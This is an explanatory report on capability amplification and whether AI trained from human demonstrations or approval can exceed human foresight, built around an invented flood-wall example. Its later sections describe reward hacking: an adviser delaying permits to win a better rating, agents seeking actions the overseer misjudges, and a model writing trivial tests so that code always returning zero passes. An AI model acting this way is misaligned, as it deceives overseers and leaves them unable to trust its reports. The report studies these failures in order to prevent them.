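# Capability amplification, and whether training that starts from humans can exceed human reasoning about long-term consequences

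## The question, and the ways a machine can be taught to act

Capability amplification is a proposed way to build an AI system that reasons better than the people who train it. Many copies of a limited reasoner work on a problem together, and a new system learns to reproduce the group's answer. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), described the idea in 2016 in response to a worry about machines that learn from people. Engineers can teach a machine by showing it what people do, or by having people score what it does. Either way, people set the standard for a good action. Since people foresee distant effects poorly, it seems that a machine that learns their standard will too.

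Christiano concluded without qualification that a system that begins with a human and then improves by trial and score would never exceed human level at working out long-term consequences or what is good. The argument might fail in a few ways. The standard for scoring could come from somewhere other than people, or the learner could combine knowledge that different people hold but nobody has put together. Machines might also help people get better at foresight, which would raise the level the learner inherits. None of these objections obviously succeeds, and deciding between them requires defining the terms carefully.

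### Two flood plans

This report uses a small invented example throughout. A town on a river has 2,000 homes on low ground and asks an AI adviser to choose between two plans that cost the same. One is a wall along the bank. The other buys out farmland upstream and lets the river spread across it in wet winters. Engineers give the wall a 10 percent chance of failing in the next thirty years, and a failure would flood every home behind it, so the expected number of flooded homes is 0.10 × 2,000 = 200. The floodplain plan takes years to finish and never stops every flood. Its expected number of flooded homes is 250, so the wall is the better choice on these numbers.

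But walls make buyers feel safe. Suppose that, before any failure, builders put up 1,500 more homes behind the wall that nobody would have built without it. The expected loss is then 0.10 × 3,500, or 350 homes, which is 100 more than under the floodplain plan. Whether the adviser picks the right plan depends on whether anything in its training led it to consider those 1,500 homes.

The adviser's *policy* is the rule that maps what it observes (river records, maps, budgets) to what it does (recommend a plan). The *horizon* is the time between an action and the consequences that matter, which here is thirty years. Its length depends on which consequences one picks. In *Act based agents*, an essay on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, Christiano lists what a person might care about when a program chooses a chess move: whether castling looks like the best move, whether the bishop survives,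 who wins, whether others respect the research team, and, at the longest horizon, whether the person lives a fulfilling life. A trainer could score the program on any of these, but Christiano says he does not know for which of them learning stays feasible.

### Three sources of a training signal

Training adjusts a policy, and something has to supply the direction of the adjustment. That can be human actions, human ratings or measured outcomes.

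A *demonstration* is a recorded human action or text that a learner practises reproducing, and *imitation learning* trains a policy to act as the demonstrators did. If the adviser is trained on five hundred old flood reports, it learns to write the report that the engineers who wrote them would have written. If those engineers counted only the homes standing on the day of the report, the adviser will too, and it will recommend the wall.

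With ratings, the adviser writes its own report and an *overseer*, meaning a person or a person with assistants, marks it. The overseer gives this mark, called *approval*, before anyone knows the consequences. Training then makes highly marked reports more likely. Rating is easier than demonstrating, since people can often recognise a good plan that they could not have drawn up. It still takes their time, and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes learning the scoring rule from people's feedback. An overseer who counts 2,000 homes will mark the floodplain plan down however the adviser arrived at it, and a scoring rule learned from such overseers will probably do the same.

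A machine can be trained on measured outcomes instead of people's opinions. A chess program gets a point for a win, whether or not anyone liked its moves. The adviser's score could be the number of homes that flood, which would include all 3,500 even if nobody had predicted the flooding. People still choose what to count, and that choice matters because a score based only on flooded homes leaves out the effects on the farmers.

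*Reinforcement learning* (RL) can use either ratings or outcomes to train a policy to do more of what earns a high score, called the *reward*. Knox's teaching slides show this as a cycle in which the agent receives an observation and a reward, acts, and receives the next observation and reward. An action might be a step in one of four directions on a simple grid, or the acceleration of each of a robot's joints. The algorithm searches for behaviour that increases the total reward over the long term. Here "long term" covers only the steps that training runs through, such as the moves of a game from first to last, and not what happens after the rewards stop.

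Today's language models mix these signals. They have a *human starting point*, meaning that a policy first learns from human text or demonstrations and other training then takes it further. The RL researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton want training to rely much more on measured outcomes. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes and disputes a passage in which they describe learning on two levels. Signals from the environment drive most of the learning, while feedback from users, such as how satisfied they are, adjusts which signals count. A small amount of human data could then support a large amount of autonomous learning. This is of limited help with the flood adviser, because the townspeople report their satisfaction in year three, when the wall is new and everyone is dry, and that report shapes what the adviser optimises next.

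### Why the distant outcome makes a poor target

Christiano argued in 2016 that people often care about consequences over years or decades, and that such consequences might be adequate for a philosopher's definition of good behaviour but of little practical use for training a machine. The first problem is the length of the training cycle. RL improves a policy by acting, scoring and adjusting, many times over. A chess program that finishes a game every minute gets 1,440 results a day. The flood adviser, acting in 2026, gets its first result in 2056 and, if the adjusted policy then acts again, its second in 2086. Advising five hundred towns at once would produce five hundred results, but they would all arrive in 2056 and describe the rivers and building habits of the decades before.

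Luck makes it even harder to judge the advice by its results, because nine in ten walls hold for the whole thirty years, whether 2,000 or 3,500 homes stand behind them. A town that chose the wall will most likely record no flooded homes, which gives the adviser a perfect score for the worse decision. Only an average over many towns would show the difference of 100 homes.

For horizons this long, Christiano saw no real option except to build the overseer's expectation of what will happen into the reward. His example was forty years, which an RL agent could not learn to handle directly. City planning poses the same problem. A system can be trained to produce plans that sound good to people, but training it to produce better plans than people do would apparently require spending billions of dollars trying out its ideas. The overseer's forecast is much cheaper and available today, but it is limited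 by the overseer's own foresight.

### Predicting and judging

An overseer who rates a thirty-year plan has to predict what will happen, such as how many homes builders will add and how often the river will flood. The overseer also has to judge how good or bad those outcomes would be, including whether sparing 100 homes from flooding justifies moving thirty farming families off their land, and whether a flood in year twenty-eight counts for as much as one next winter. In 2056 the town can count its homes to find out who predicted well, but no measurement will settle how to weigh a farmer's loss against a flooded home.

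A system could therefore be far better than people at one job and ordinary at the other. It might forecast the number of new homes to within ten, but weigh the farmers' interests no better than the town council does. In practice the two jobs are hard to separate. To judge whether a plan leaves the town in a good state, an overseer has to know whether the people of 2056 will still understand their flood defences and be able to change them. That is mostly a question of fact, though it sounds like one about values, and an overseer with decent values can approve a bad plan by getting it wrong.

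### What it would mean to exceed people

People use "exceeding human level" for quite different achievements, and the argument about foresight bears on only one of them.

A machine can do what people do, faster and more cheaply. In his essay on act-based agents, Christiano accepts that a person may take a few days over a decision that an AI makes in a few seconds. If the person takes three eight-hour days and the AI takes three seconds, the AI is 28,800 times faster but has no more foresight. One overseer can also supervise many agents. The approval-directed agent, which Christiano describes in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, takes whatever action it predicts the overseer would rate highest, so the overseer doesn't have to rate each action. Such agents could write reports for a thousand towns by evening, but every report might still recommend the wrong plan.

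A machine can also make fewer careless mistakes than the people it learns from. Suppose the engineers know that new building follows a wall, but forget to include this in one report out of five. An adviser trained on their work may learn their usual practice without the lapses. It would then do better than the average engineer, and perhaps better than every individual engineer over a year of reports, using only what the engineers already knew.

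The hard case is a consequence that no person would foresee. No engineer has thought of the 1,500 homes, and none would after a week of work. Christiano grants that an optimal agent may choose actions whose consequences the overseer would welcome but cannot anticipate. A chess program, for example, should play good moves whatever its overseer thinks of them. The simple argument rules out only the ability to foresee consequences that no person would. A system that outperforms most people at some task therefore does not refute the argument unless we know that it did so through such foresight, and not just through speed or consistency.

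Some researchers would rather keep the limit. Christiano uses "act-based" for agents that work from their users' short-term preferences, and he concedes that they "only have as much foresight as the user". He calls this a fundamental drawback but adds that it is, in some sense, why they are robust. Nearly a decade later, on the podcast AXRP (2025), the researcher David Lindner described a training method that imposes the limit on purpose. Human feedback rewards long-term plans only if people can understand them and judge them good, because some of the plans people cannot understand would be harmful or would merely exploit the scoring. Under that rule, the adviser gets no credit for preferring the floodplain unless the overseer can see why. The adviser can still go somewhat beyond the overseer's own foresight, since an overseer who would never have thought of the 1,500 homes might easily follow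 the reasoning once it is written down.

### Whose ability sets the limit

So far "human level" has meant one person working alone. Christiano objected to that reading in an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. They were discussing "genies", AIs that carry out a series of human orders, each limited in scope. At the time, Arbital's article *Task-directed AGI* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI as versatile as a person) defined genies as relying mainly on the human ability to pick short-term strategies that lead to long-term value. Christiano answered that "human ability" must logically mean the ability of humans working together with other genies, which he called a key fact and thought should not be controversial.

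Yudkowsky replied that he meant something else by the phrase. A genie leaves forecasting the far future to its users, and things go well if they have connected their short-term orders to the long-term results they want. An act-based agent, as he understood it, would make the forecast internally while predicting which strategies people would approve. Christiano accepted roughly this contrast, in which the genie asks people for its objectives and the act-based agent predicts what they would say if asked.

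He thought that asking people would soon become impractical. Every medium- or long-term decision needs a person, who needs AI assistants to decide well, and those assistants need people for their own decisions. With five assistants per decision and three further levels below the first, a single choice requires 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 human judgements. Yudkowsky worried instead about predicting people accurately across everything they care about. He thought this was very hard, and much harder than getting a burrito from a cautious genie that has no idea what people would think of the long-term impact of AI burrito-making on society.

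They disagreed about cost and safety, but in both designs the long-range forecast starts with what people can work out. Christiano's correction is that those people can have help. The flood adviser's overseer may have a hydrologist's model, a week of computing time and ten AI assistants, so it would be strange to limit the adviser to what the overseer could work out with a pencil. But the correction doesn't establish how much the assistants add. If all ten learned from engineers who never thought of the new homes, they may all forecast 200 flooded homes and make the overseer more confident in the wall. To do better, the group has to find something that each member would have missed alone.

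## What copying human demonstrations can teach

Imitation is the simplest case in which a learner might learn more than any one person knew, because the demonstrations usually come from many people. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Imitation-based agent*, credits Christiano with making plain imitation the base case for larger schemes in which AIs imitate people who already have AI help. Those schemes inherit the base case's strengths and flaws.

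### The data, the loss and a perfect copy

The training data are records of people at work. Each record, called a trajectory, lists what the demonstrator observed at each step and what they did next. In the standard method, *behaviour cloning*, the learner predicts the demonstrator's action from the observation, and training tries to reduce a measure of error called the loss. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, define the simplest loss as the share of steps on which the learner's action differs from the demonstrator's. For example, 500 flood reports with ten decisions each give 5,000 predictions, and 250 mismatches make a loss of 0.05. The loss doesn't depend on how the actions turned out or whether the demonstrator acted well.

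Language model training uses a finer measure, the logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to what the person did. In the example of the engineers who forget to include new building in one report out of five, a learner that gives "include" a probability of 0.8 has an average loss of 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61, or about 0.50. A learner that gives it 0.99, which is closer to what a careful engineer would do, has an average loss of about 0.93. The loss is lowest at 0.8, the rate at which the engineers include new building. Because the loss is calculated the same way for a lapse as for a considered decision, a perfect copy reproduces the whole distribution of human actions, including the lapses.

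### How small errors grow

Real learners copy imperfectly, and in a task with many steps one error can lead to more. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out that ordinary statistical learning assumes test cases come from the same source as the training cases. Imitation breaks this assumption because the imitator's own actions help determine what it observes next. Suppose the flood adviser manages the town's defences year by year and mistakenly orders half a wall in year four. No engineer in the data ever faced half a wall, so the adviser has little to guide it in year five and will probably err again.

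*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the number of steps in an episode. (Researchers call that number the horizon. It counts actions, whereas the thirty years in the flood example are the wait for consequences.) The loss can grow this fast because a longer episode raises both the chance of an error and the number of points an error can lose. Suppose the learner errs on 1 step in 1,000 and each step can earn up to one point. In a ten-step episode, the chance of an error is at most 1 percent and an error can lose at most ten points, so the expected loss is at most 0.1 points. In a hundred-step episode, those limits rise to 10 percent and a hundred points, so the expected loss is at most 10 points, which is a hundred times as large for an episode ten times as long.

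Early remedies kept the expert involved during training. Ross and Bagnell trained over several episodes, slowly shifting control from the expert's policy to the learned one, and reported better performance on a 3D racing game and on Mario Bros. In DAgger, an algorithm from Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, the learner acts and the expert labels the situations the learner gets into, so the learner also sees how to recover.

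Foster and colleagues revised this account in 2024 by analysing the logarithmic loss. That loss adds up over a whole trajectory, so enough demonstrations can limit the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in the episode, however long it is. If that chance is 1 percent, the learner loses on average at most 0.1 points over ten steps and at most 1 point over a hundred. This bound grows in proportion to the episode's length rather than to its square. Where the total payoff is fixed, such as one point for arriving, the bound does not depend on length.

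The result holds only if the learner can represent the expert's policy and uses one rule for all steps. Learning a separate rule for each step makes the shortfall grow with the square of the episode's length again. The expert must also be deterministic, always doing the same thing in the same situation. For experts whose actions vary, Foster and colleagues prove that growth with the square is unavoidable in general, though growth becomes linear under a condition similar to being able to recover from mistakes. That condition matters for human demonstrations because people's actions vary a good deal. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, both with trained programs as experts, the copy's shortfall stayed flat or shrank slightly as episodes got longer. Results on generating text were similar but less clear-cut.

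All of these bounds limit how much worse the copy can be than the demonstrator. An adviser that copied its engineers perfectly would still count 2,000 homes if they did. The revision removes one reason to expect copies to do much worse than people on long tasks, but leaves open whether a copy can do better.

### Averaging out slips

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines a learner as "transcending" its sources if it earns a higher average reward than the best single expert who produced its data. The paper first proves that a perfect copy never does this if all experts are equally likely to answer every kind of question. The copy's behaviour is an average of theirs, so its expected reward is the average of their rewards. If three engineers would score 60, 70 and 80, the copy would average 70.

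Engineers can break the tie after training by lowering a setting called *temperature* when the model generates answers. At temperature 1, the model samples actions with the probabilities it learned. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the actions that were already most likely, and close to zero the model almost always picks the most likely one, in effect letting the experts vote on each decision. The adviser that learned to include new building in 80 percent of reports would then include it in nearly all of them.

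Zhang and colleagues tested this in chess. They took human games from the Lichess database, which holds about a billion, and kept only those between players rated below a cap. For each cap, they trained a 50-million-parameter language model, ChessFormer, to predict the next character in written records of these games. The models were not given the board, the rules or scores for moves. Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500 (a separate comparison in the same paper puts the model with the 1000 cap at about 1450). The model with a cap of 1500 did not exceed its cap.

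The gain came mostly from a few positions. In games played by the model with the 1000 cap, low temperature raised the average chance of winning by only about two percentage points, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably for most of a game and then blunder, each at a different moment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player compared with one rated 2000. Their measure of variety in players' moves fell as the cap rose. They also say that none of this is evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. Tom Cunningham's *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) had earlier listed the same effect, noise, first among five ways an imitator could do better than people.

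The accuracy gained by majority voting depends on people making different mistakes. If three judges each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70 percent of the time, with independent errors, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4 percent of the time. With five judges, this rises to about 83.7 percent.

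Now suppose the judges all get the same 30 percent of questions wrong. The majority is then right 70 percent of the time, however many of them vote. A mixed case is probably more realistic. If the judges all miss the same 20 percent of questions and make independent errors on the rest, voting helps but can't raise accuracy above 80 percent.

| Errors among judges who are each right 70% of the time | Three judges | Very many judges |
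|---|---|---|
| All independent | 78.4% | close to 100% |
| 20% of questions missed by everyone, other errors independent | 76.6% | 80% |
| All shared | 70% | 70% |

Voting can also reduce accuracy. If each judge gets a question right only 30 percent of the time, a majority of three gets it right 21.6 percent of the time. Sampling at low temperature similarly removes rare insights along with careless mistakes. If 5 flood reports in 500 mention the extra homes behind the wall, a model that copies the writers faithfully mentions them in 1 percent of its reports, but at low temperature it never does.

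### Pooling what different people know

Keeping that rare person's insight requires more than a vote. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the chess work to experts who know different things. They created a large set of connected facts about fictional people and places, which no model could have encountered before, and gave each simulated expert some true facts and some false ones. They then generated paragraphs from each expert's beliefs and trained GPT-2, a small language model, on them.

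When the experts' errors were independent, the results were stronger than in chess. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20 percent of the facts, the model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly at temperature zero. This is possible because each question has many wrong answers, so the errors are spread among them and the correct answer is usually still the most common.

Abreu and colleagues then dropped the assumption that everyone writes about everything. They divided the facts into 5,000 areas and had experts write more about the areas they knew. Even when each expert knew only 1 percent of the facts, the model came close to perfect accuracy if there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about their own areas.

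A two-person example shows why this works without any vote. Suppose a housing economist answers 90 percent of questions about builders correctly and 30 percent of questions about rivers, and a hydrologist does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of each, either one alone scores 60 percent. If each writes 80 percent of the text on their own subject, a plain copy scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 78 percent. If each writes only 20 percent of the text on their own subject, it scores 42 percent. Abreu and colleagues prove the general condition for two experts: on average, the expert who is better on a question must also be more likely to have written the text about it. That condition is hard to meet for thirty-year effects, because people who write confidently about the distant future aren't necessarily right about it.

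One test used questions that no single expert could answer. Each required joining two facts that different experts held, such as where a person was born and who governs that place. A larger model, with a billion parameters, was trained on 80,000 examples in which a single expert knew both facts. On new questions that combined facts from different experts, it answered 34 percent correctly, compared with 20 percent for guessing based on which names tend to occur together. Varying the phrasing of the single facts raised its accuracy to 37 percent, and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60 percent.

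This is the closest match to the example of the missing 1,500 homes. An adviser may learn from a study of house prices that buyers trust a new wall, from a builder's report that construction follows buyers, and from an engineering manual that walls fail. It could then put together a consequence that none of the writers had in mind. But the links supplied in the experiment were simply true or false, and a forecast also depends on how strong each link is. Which plan is better depends on whether builders add 150 homes or 1,500, and possibly nobody has written down the information needed to work that out. Abreu and colleagues note that their scheme leaves out skill discovery, meaning abilities that cannot be assembled from what the sources already had.

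### Inferring what the demonstrators wanted

A learner can also outperform a demonstrator by adopting the demonstrator's goal and finding a better way to reach it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* does this by looking for a reward that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour. The learner needs an assumption about how people choose actions given what they want, for instance that they pick the better option nine times in ten. It then looks for the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable, and plans its own actions to earn that reward. A learner with a better model of the world than the engineers could, in principle, infer that they wanted fewer flooded homes and recommend the floodplain.

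A learner can mistake what people want if it wrongly assumes they foresaw the consequences of their choices. Suppose three engineers each recommend a wall in towns where the floodplain would have spared more homes. One learner assumes that they foresaw the new building a wall would bring, and that they choose the best option for their goal nine times in ten. If they wanted fewer flooded homes, all three made a mistake, which has a probability of 0.1³, or 0.001. If they wanted something a wall does provide, such as more housing on low ground, the same recommendations have a probability of 0.9³, or 0.729. A learner that initially considered both goals equally likely would now favour the second by 729 to 1 and go on to pursue it efficiently. A learner that assumes the engineers never thought about new building would instead conclude that they wanted fewer flooded homes. More recommendations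 like these would make each learner more confident in its own conclusion.

Rohin Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* says that to outperform people on a task from their demonstrations alone, a learner has to detect the mistakes in those demonstrations. The demonstrations don't label the mistakes, and a learner that treats everything people did as intended ends up imitating them. Inverse RL can therefore exceed human foresight only if it has a better model of what will happen and a correct account of what the demonstrators failed to see, both of which must come from outside the demonstrations.

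### Strong students and weak teachers

Large language models bring knowledge from outside the demonstrations, because they have read a great deal before anyone shows them a particular task. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied what happens when such a model learns from a less able teacher. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger student model on those labels, including the mistakes. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers, then measured how much of the performance gap between the small model and this copy the student had closed.

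In one image-recognition experiment, the weak teacher, an older network called AlexNet, classified 56.6 percent of images correctly. The strong model reached 74.9 percent when trained on correct labels and 64.2 percent when trained on AlexNet's labels. With AlexNet's labels, it closed 7.6 of the 18.3 points between AlexNet's score and its own best score, or about 42 percent of the gap.

On 22 language tasks, a GPT-4-class student with a GPT-2-level teacher typically closed about half the gap. It closed nearly 80 percent when training also rewarded it for confidence in its own answers, even where they disagreed with the teacher's labels. Results on chess puzzles were mixed, with almost no gain from the weakest teachers. Students did worst at predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, the task closest of the three to judging what people consider good, and usually closed only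 about 10 percent of the gap.

So a student trained on a weaker teacher's labels can clearly exceed that teacher. But the extra ability came from the student's earlier training, which Burns and colleagues warn included plenty of human text showing how to do such tasks well. The weak labels mostly indicated which of the student's existing abilities to use.

How much the student improved on its teacher depended on the pattern of the teacher's errors. In one test, the researchers flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as a weak teacher's, and the student became much more accurate than its labels. In another, they kept label accuracy the same but built the teacher so that the student could reproduce its answers exactly, and the student did hardly better than the teacher. They also added the weak teacher's answer to the text of every question, which made copying trivial.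 Students then closed 0.2 percent of the gap on average, compared with around 20 percent on the original tasks, and even the confidence method closed less than 5 percent.

That last result is worrying for the flood adviser. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, as Burns and colleagues point out, so human errors would be easy for them to copy. In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did, but those students had no special practice in imitating small language models, whereas a model trained on millions of human arguments has had a lot of practice in imitating people.

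The same reading could also give a model knowledge that its teachers lack. If Anyone Builds It's *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* argues that training an AI to predict humans is enough, in principle, for it to surpass them. This argument is worth taking seriously because human text records what happened as well as what people expected. Predicting the next line of a table of flooded homes takes some understanding of rivers, whatever the table's compiler believed. But when asked to continue an engineer's report, a model that has learned about rivers this way will still write what the engineer would have written. Its better forecast may never appear without other training or prompting to elicit it.

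### Which kind of error thirty-year judgements contain

The experiments so far all had known correct answers. Nobody has these for the flood plans, so we can only infer what kinds of errors engineers make in them. Some errors are surely independent, as when one engineer misreads a table, another assumes too high a failure rate, and a third is in a hurry. Training a model to copy many engineers and sampling it at low temperature should remove most of these errors. The gain could be considerable if current practice is as careless as in the one-report-in-five example.

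But the shared part is probably larger than in chess. A chess player who blunders loses within the hour, and thousands of such losses teach players which moves to avoid. An engineer who overlooks the homes behind a wall may retire before the wall fails, and most walls never fail. Without correction, a manual can pass a mistake on to a generation of students. Their agreement would look like that of independent judges, and a model trained to imitate their reports would become more confident in the error with each one.

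Errors common to one profession may be absent from another. Insurers, estate agents and builders have their own reasons to notice what gets built behind a flood wall, and the fact-pooling experiments give some hope that a model could combine their knowledge with the engineers'. A practical test would be to search text from outside the profession, written before anyone saw the outcome, for the consequence the engineers missed. If it appears there, copying could teach it, provided that training makes the model use it. Neither a vote nor more demonstrations will supply a consequence that appears nowhere, even in pieces.

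A further problem arises when people judge which outcome is better, because the figure of 78.4 percent applies only if there is a right answer that they are trying to reach. When townspeople disagree about how many flooded homes would justify moving a farming family, some of the disagreement comes from mistakes they would correct on reflection, and averaging may help with those. The rest comes from differences in what they value, and voting on those just applies the majority's weighting to everyone.

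## Training on human approval, and the limit of the overseer's foresight

An overseer who rates proposals can teach something that no demonstration contains. If the flood adviser writes a report unlike any in the records and the overseer sees that it is good, training on that rating makes the adviser more likely to write similar reports. But the rating doesn't reward merits the overseer fails to see, and a thirty-year plan may have many of them.

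### Taking the action with the highest expected rating

In his Arbital essay on approval-directed agents, Christiano calls the overseer Hugh and the agent Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. If Arthur could answer questions in plain English, the program could be a simple loop that queries him for the score between 0 and 1 that Hugh would give each action after considering the facts for a few hours. If Arthur can learn only from examples, Hugh rates some actions and Arthur predicts how Hugh would rate the rest.

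No other procedure would choose actions that Hugh rates more highly. Christiano finds this comforting, but says it doesn't make Arthur optimal. Suppose that in a chess game, Arthur has worked out that giving up its queen wins in fifteen moves, while Hugh sees only a lost queen. Hugh gives the sacrifice a low rating, so Arthur plays something else. Christiano claims more generally that the lesser of their two abilities limits the quality of the decision, because Arthur acts only on what looks good to both of them.

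The adviser's recommendations can be limited by the overseer's foresight or by its own ability to predict the overseer's judgment. Suppose the flood adviser correctly forecasts 350 flooded homes with the wall and 250 with the floodplain, but predicts that its overseer will forecast only 200 with the wall. It recommends the wall despite its own better forecast, because the wall will get the higher rating. Now suppose the overseer would think of the 1,500 extra homes after long deliberation, but the adviser is too weak to predict this. It expects the overseer to prefer the wall and again recommends it.

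Christiano thinks these agents fail gracefully. If Hugh is bored and rates superficially, he gets a half-hearted agent rather than one working against him. If the agent is cleverer than he expected, it can't use all of its cleverness, but he could discover and fix this by trial and error. It is more worrying if Hugh rates an action highly because he misunderstands it, since an agent that maximises his ratings may search for such actions. Christiano proposes applying approval to the agent's internal decisions as well. Hugh would not approve of a search for his own mistakes, so the agent would not start one.

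### Four ways to raise the limit

Christiano gives five reasons why Hugh might still want such an agent. One is that Hugh can oversee many agents at once, which makes advice easier to get but doesn't improve it. The other four are ways to raise the limit.

The agent can aim for the rating Hugh would give after thinking for far longer than is practical. An overseer who normally spends ten minutes on a flood plan might think of the builders in the third hour. Christiano is wary of very long reflection because it could change Hugh, who might come to care less about the real world or become convinced that he lives in a simulation. A few hours at a desk under normal conditions seems much safer to Christiano, but it gives up much of the possible gain. Those few hours also won't help if no engineer would think of the new homes in a week.

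Hugh could also rate smaller decisions, such as a chess program's choices about which lines of play to examine, rather than its final move. He may not know whether a sacrifice wins, but he can tell that the program ought to check the opponent's captures. Christiano expects that if the program makes billions of these small choices a second, each as Hugh would want after careful thought, the whole system will be much smarter than Hugh. It might make decisions too subtle for him to understand.

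The lesser-of-two-abilities limit applies to each decision Hugh rates, not to what a long series of approved decisions can achieve. A flood overseer might approve of looking up what builders did behind walls in forty other towns, then of adding a similar number of homes to the count, then of multiplying by the chance of failure. Each step is ordinary, but the total of 350 may still surprise the person who approved them all. Errors can also build up over many steps. If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a mistake that the overseer would miss, and the mistakes are independent, a chain of 1,000 steps has no such mistakes only about 37 percent of the time.

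Hugh's imagined self can have powerful computers, many assistants, long periods of time and the benefit of hindsight. His abilities can also grow in stages. An early agent might advise him on how to define a better overseer, help him while he rates, or oversee a more powerful successor. Capability amplification develops this idea by using copies of the agent as assistants. Christiano expects the process to head in the right direction if the early overseers approve of stronger ones and can recognise real improvements. The second condition is demanding. For example, an overseer who doesn't know that people build homes behind flood walls may find it hard to tell whether a successor that counts those homes is reasoning better or is just more pessimistic.

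### A forecast in place of the outcome

An approval rating uses the overseer's forecast of a distant outcome in place of the outcome. Even if he has considered everything relevant, the rating will contain errors, which can easily hide a small difference between two actions.

In Christiano's example, an overseer evaluates a cup of coffee for Alice. The overseer could estimate how happy she will be in a year if she drinks it and if she doesn't, then subtract, but the errors in those estimates would be larger than the coffee's effect. He suggests asking directly which of two actions is better and by how much. Two agents can then each propose an action, with one agent's gain equal to the other's loss.

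The true difference between the flood plans is 100 homes in favour of the floodplain. Suppose an overseer who has thought of the new building estimates each plan separately, with independent, bell-shaped errors that have a standard deviation of 200 homes. The error in the difference has a standard deviation of about 283 homes, so he prefers the right plan only 64 percent of the time. If he compares the plans directly, many of his mistakes, such as a wrong guess about future rainfall, affect both plans and largely cancel. If the remaining error in the difference has a standard deviation of 50 homes, he prefers the right plan about 98 percent of the time.

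An overseer who forgets the new building makes a different kind of error. On average, he believes the wall is better by 50 homes. He would wrongly choose it 57 percent of the time if he estimated each option separately, and 84 percent of the time if he used the better method of comparing them directly.

Hindsight can help with the omission. The overseer can let the agent act, observe the short-term consequences and forecast the rest before rating the action. If the town has issued permits for 450 homes behind the wall by year three, he will probably notice them. But counting only those 450 homes gives an expected loss of 0.10 × 2,450, or 245 homes, which still makes the wall look slightly better than the floodplain at 250. He has to realise that more homes are coming. The town also builds only one of the two plans, so he still has to guess how the other would have gone. Waiting three years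 therefore leaves him with a shorter forecast to make, but each round of training then takes three years.

An overseer who knows more than the agent did must also choose his ratings carefully. In Christiano's example, Arthur can drive across a bridge or wait. He thinks the bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the action that is actually better and 0 to the other, driving has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. If Hugh instead gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for waiting and −1,000 for driving onto a bridge that collapses, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 − 10, or about −9, so Arthur waits.

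Rating flood plans after thirty years carries the same risk. The wall holds nine times in ten, and whenever it holds, it looks like the better choice. If an overseer gives 1 to the plan that turned out better and 0 to the other, the wall averages 0.9, and the adviser learns to pick the plan with the larger expected loss. Scoring each plan by the number of homes flooded avoids this.

Ratings based on results also give the agent a reason to influence what the overseer will see. An adviser rated in year three could recommend delaying building permits until year four. The overseer would then see an empty field behind the wall and give a good rating.

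### MONA: approval without later rewards

*Reward hacking* means getting a high reward in a way the designer would not want. Delaying the permits is a multi-step case, because the delay gains nothing until the later rating. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a way to remove the incentive for such plans even when the overseer can't detect them.

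Let r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on be the rewards at successive steps. Ordinary RL chooses the first action to maximise the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

until the episode ends. The discount γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA chooses the first action to maximise

r₁ + A₁

where A₁ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves prospects for the rest of the task. The second action maximises r₂ + A₂, and so on. Under ordinary RL, a high reward at step three can strengthen the action at step one that made it possible. Under MONA it can't. The optimisation is therefore short-sighted (myopic), while the approval looks ahead, so the agent can still learn a long plan if the overseer approves of each step towards it.

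Approval must not depend on observing what the action led to, or it would bring later rewards back into the agent's training. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, given this separation, an agent choosing an action has an incentive to influence only that action's immediate result, reward and approval, whereas an ordinary RL agent also has an incentive to influence every later state and reward. So the adviser would get no credit in year one for a flattering review in year three. Its approval would depend on what the overseer thinks of delaying building permits, which he would probably find odd.

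MONA doesn't prevent reward hacks that fit within one step. For example, an agent can still win approval by writing a report that says what the overseer wants to hear. Farquhar and colleagues hope that other methods can deal with such cases, which are often easier to spot. Lindner, who worked on MONA, said on the AXRP podcast that ordinary chatbot training from human ratings is already close to MONA, because developers typically optimise a single response. Using MONA makes more difference for agents that work for hours. Lindner gave the example of letting a research agent work for an hour and then asking whether its approach is good, instead of letting it work for a day and scoring the result.

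### What happened in three tests

Farquhar and colleagues built three small environments in which they knew what the hack would be. Two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on two-step tasks. In these two, ordinary RL and MONA received the same ratings and differed only in whether the reward for the second step affected the first action.

In the programming task, the model first wrote ten tests for a coding problem, and a second language model scored whether they were valid and correct. The model then wrote code and earned a reward based on the share of its own tests that the code passed. It could hack this reward by writing correct but trivial tests. For example, if the function was supposed to count items, the model could test only the empty list and then write code that always returns zero.

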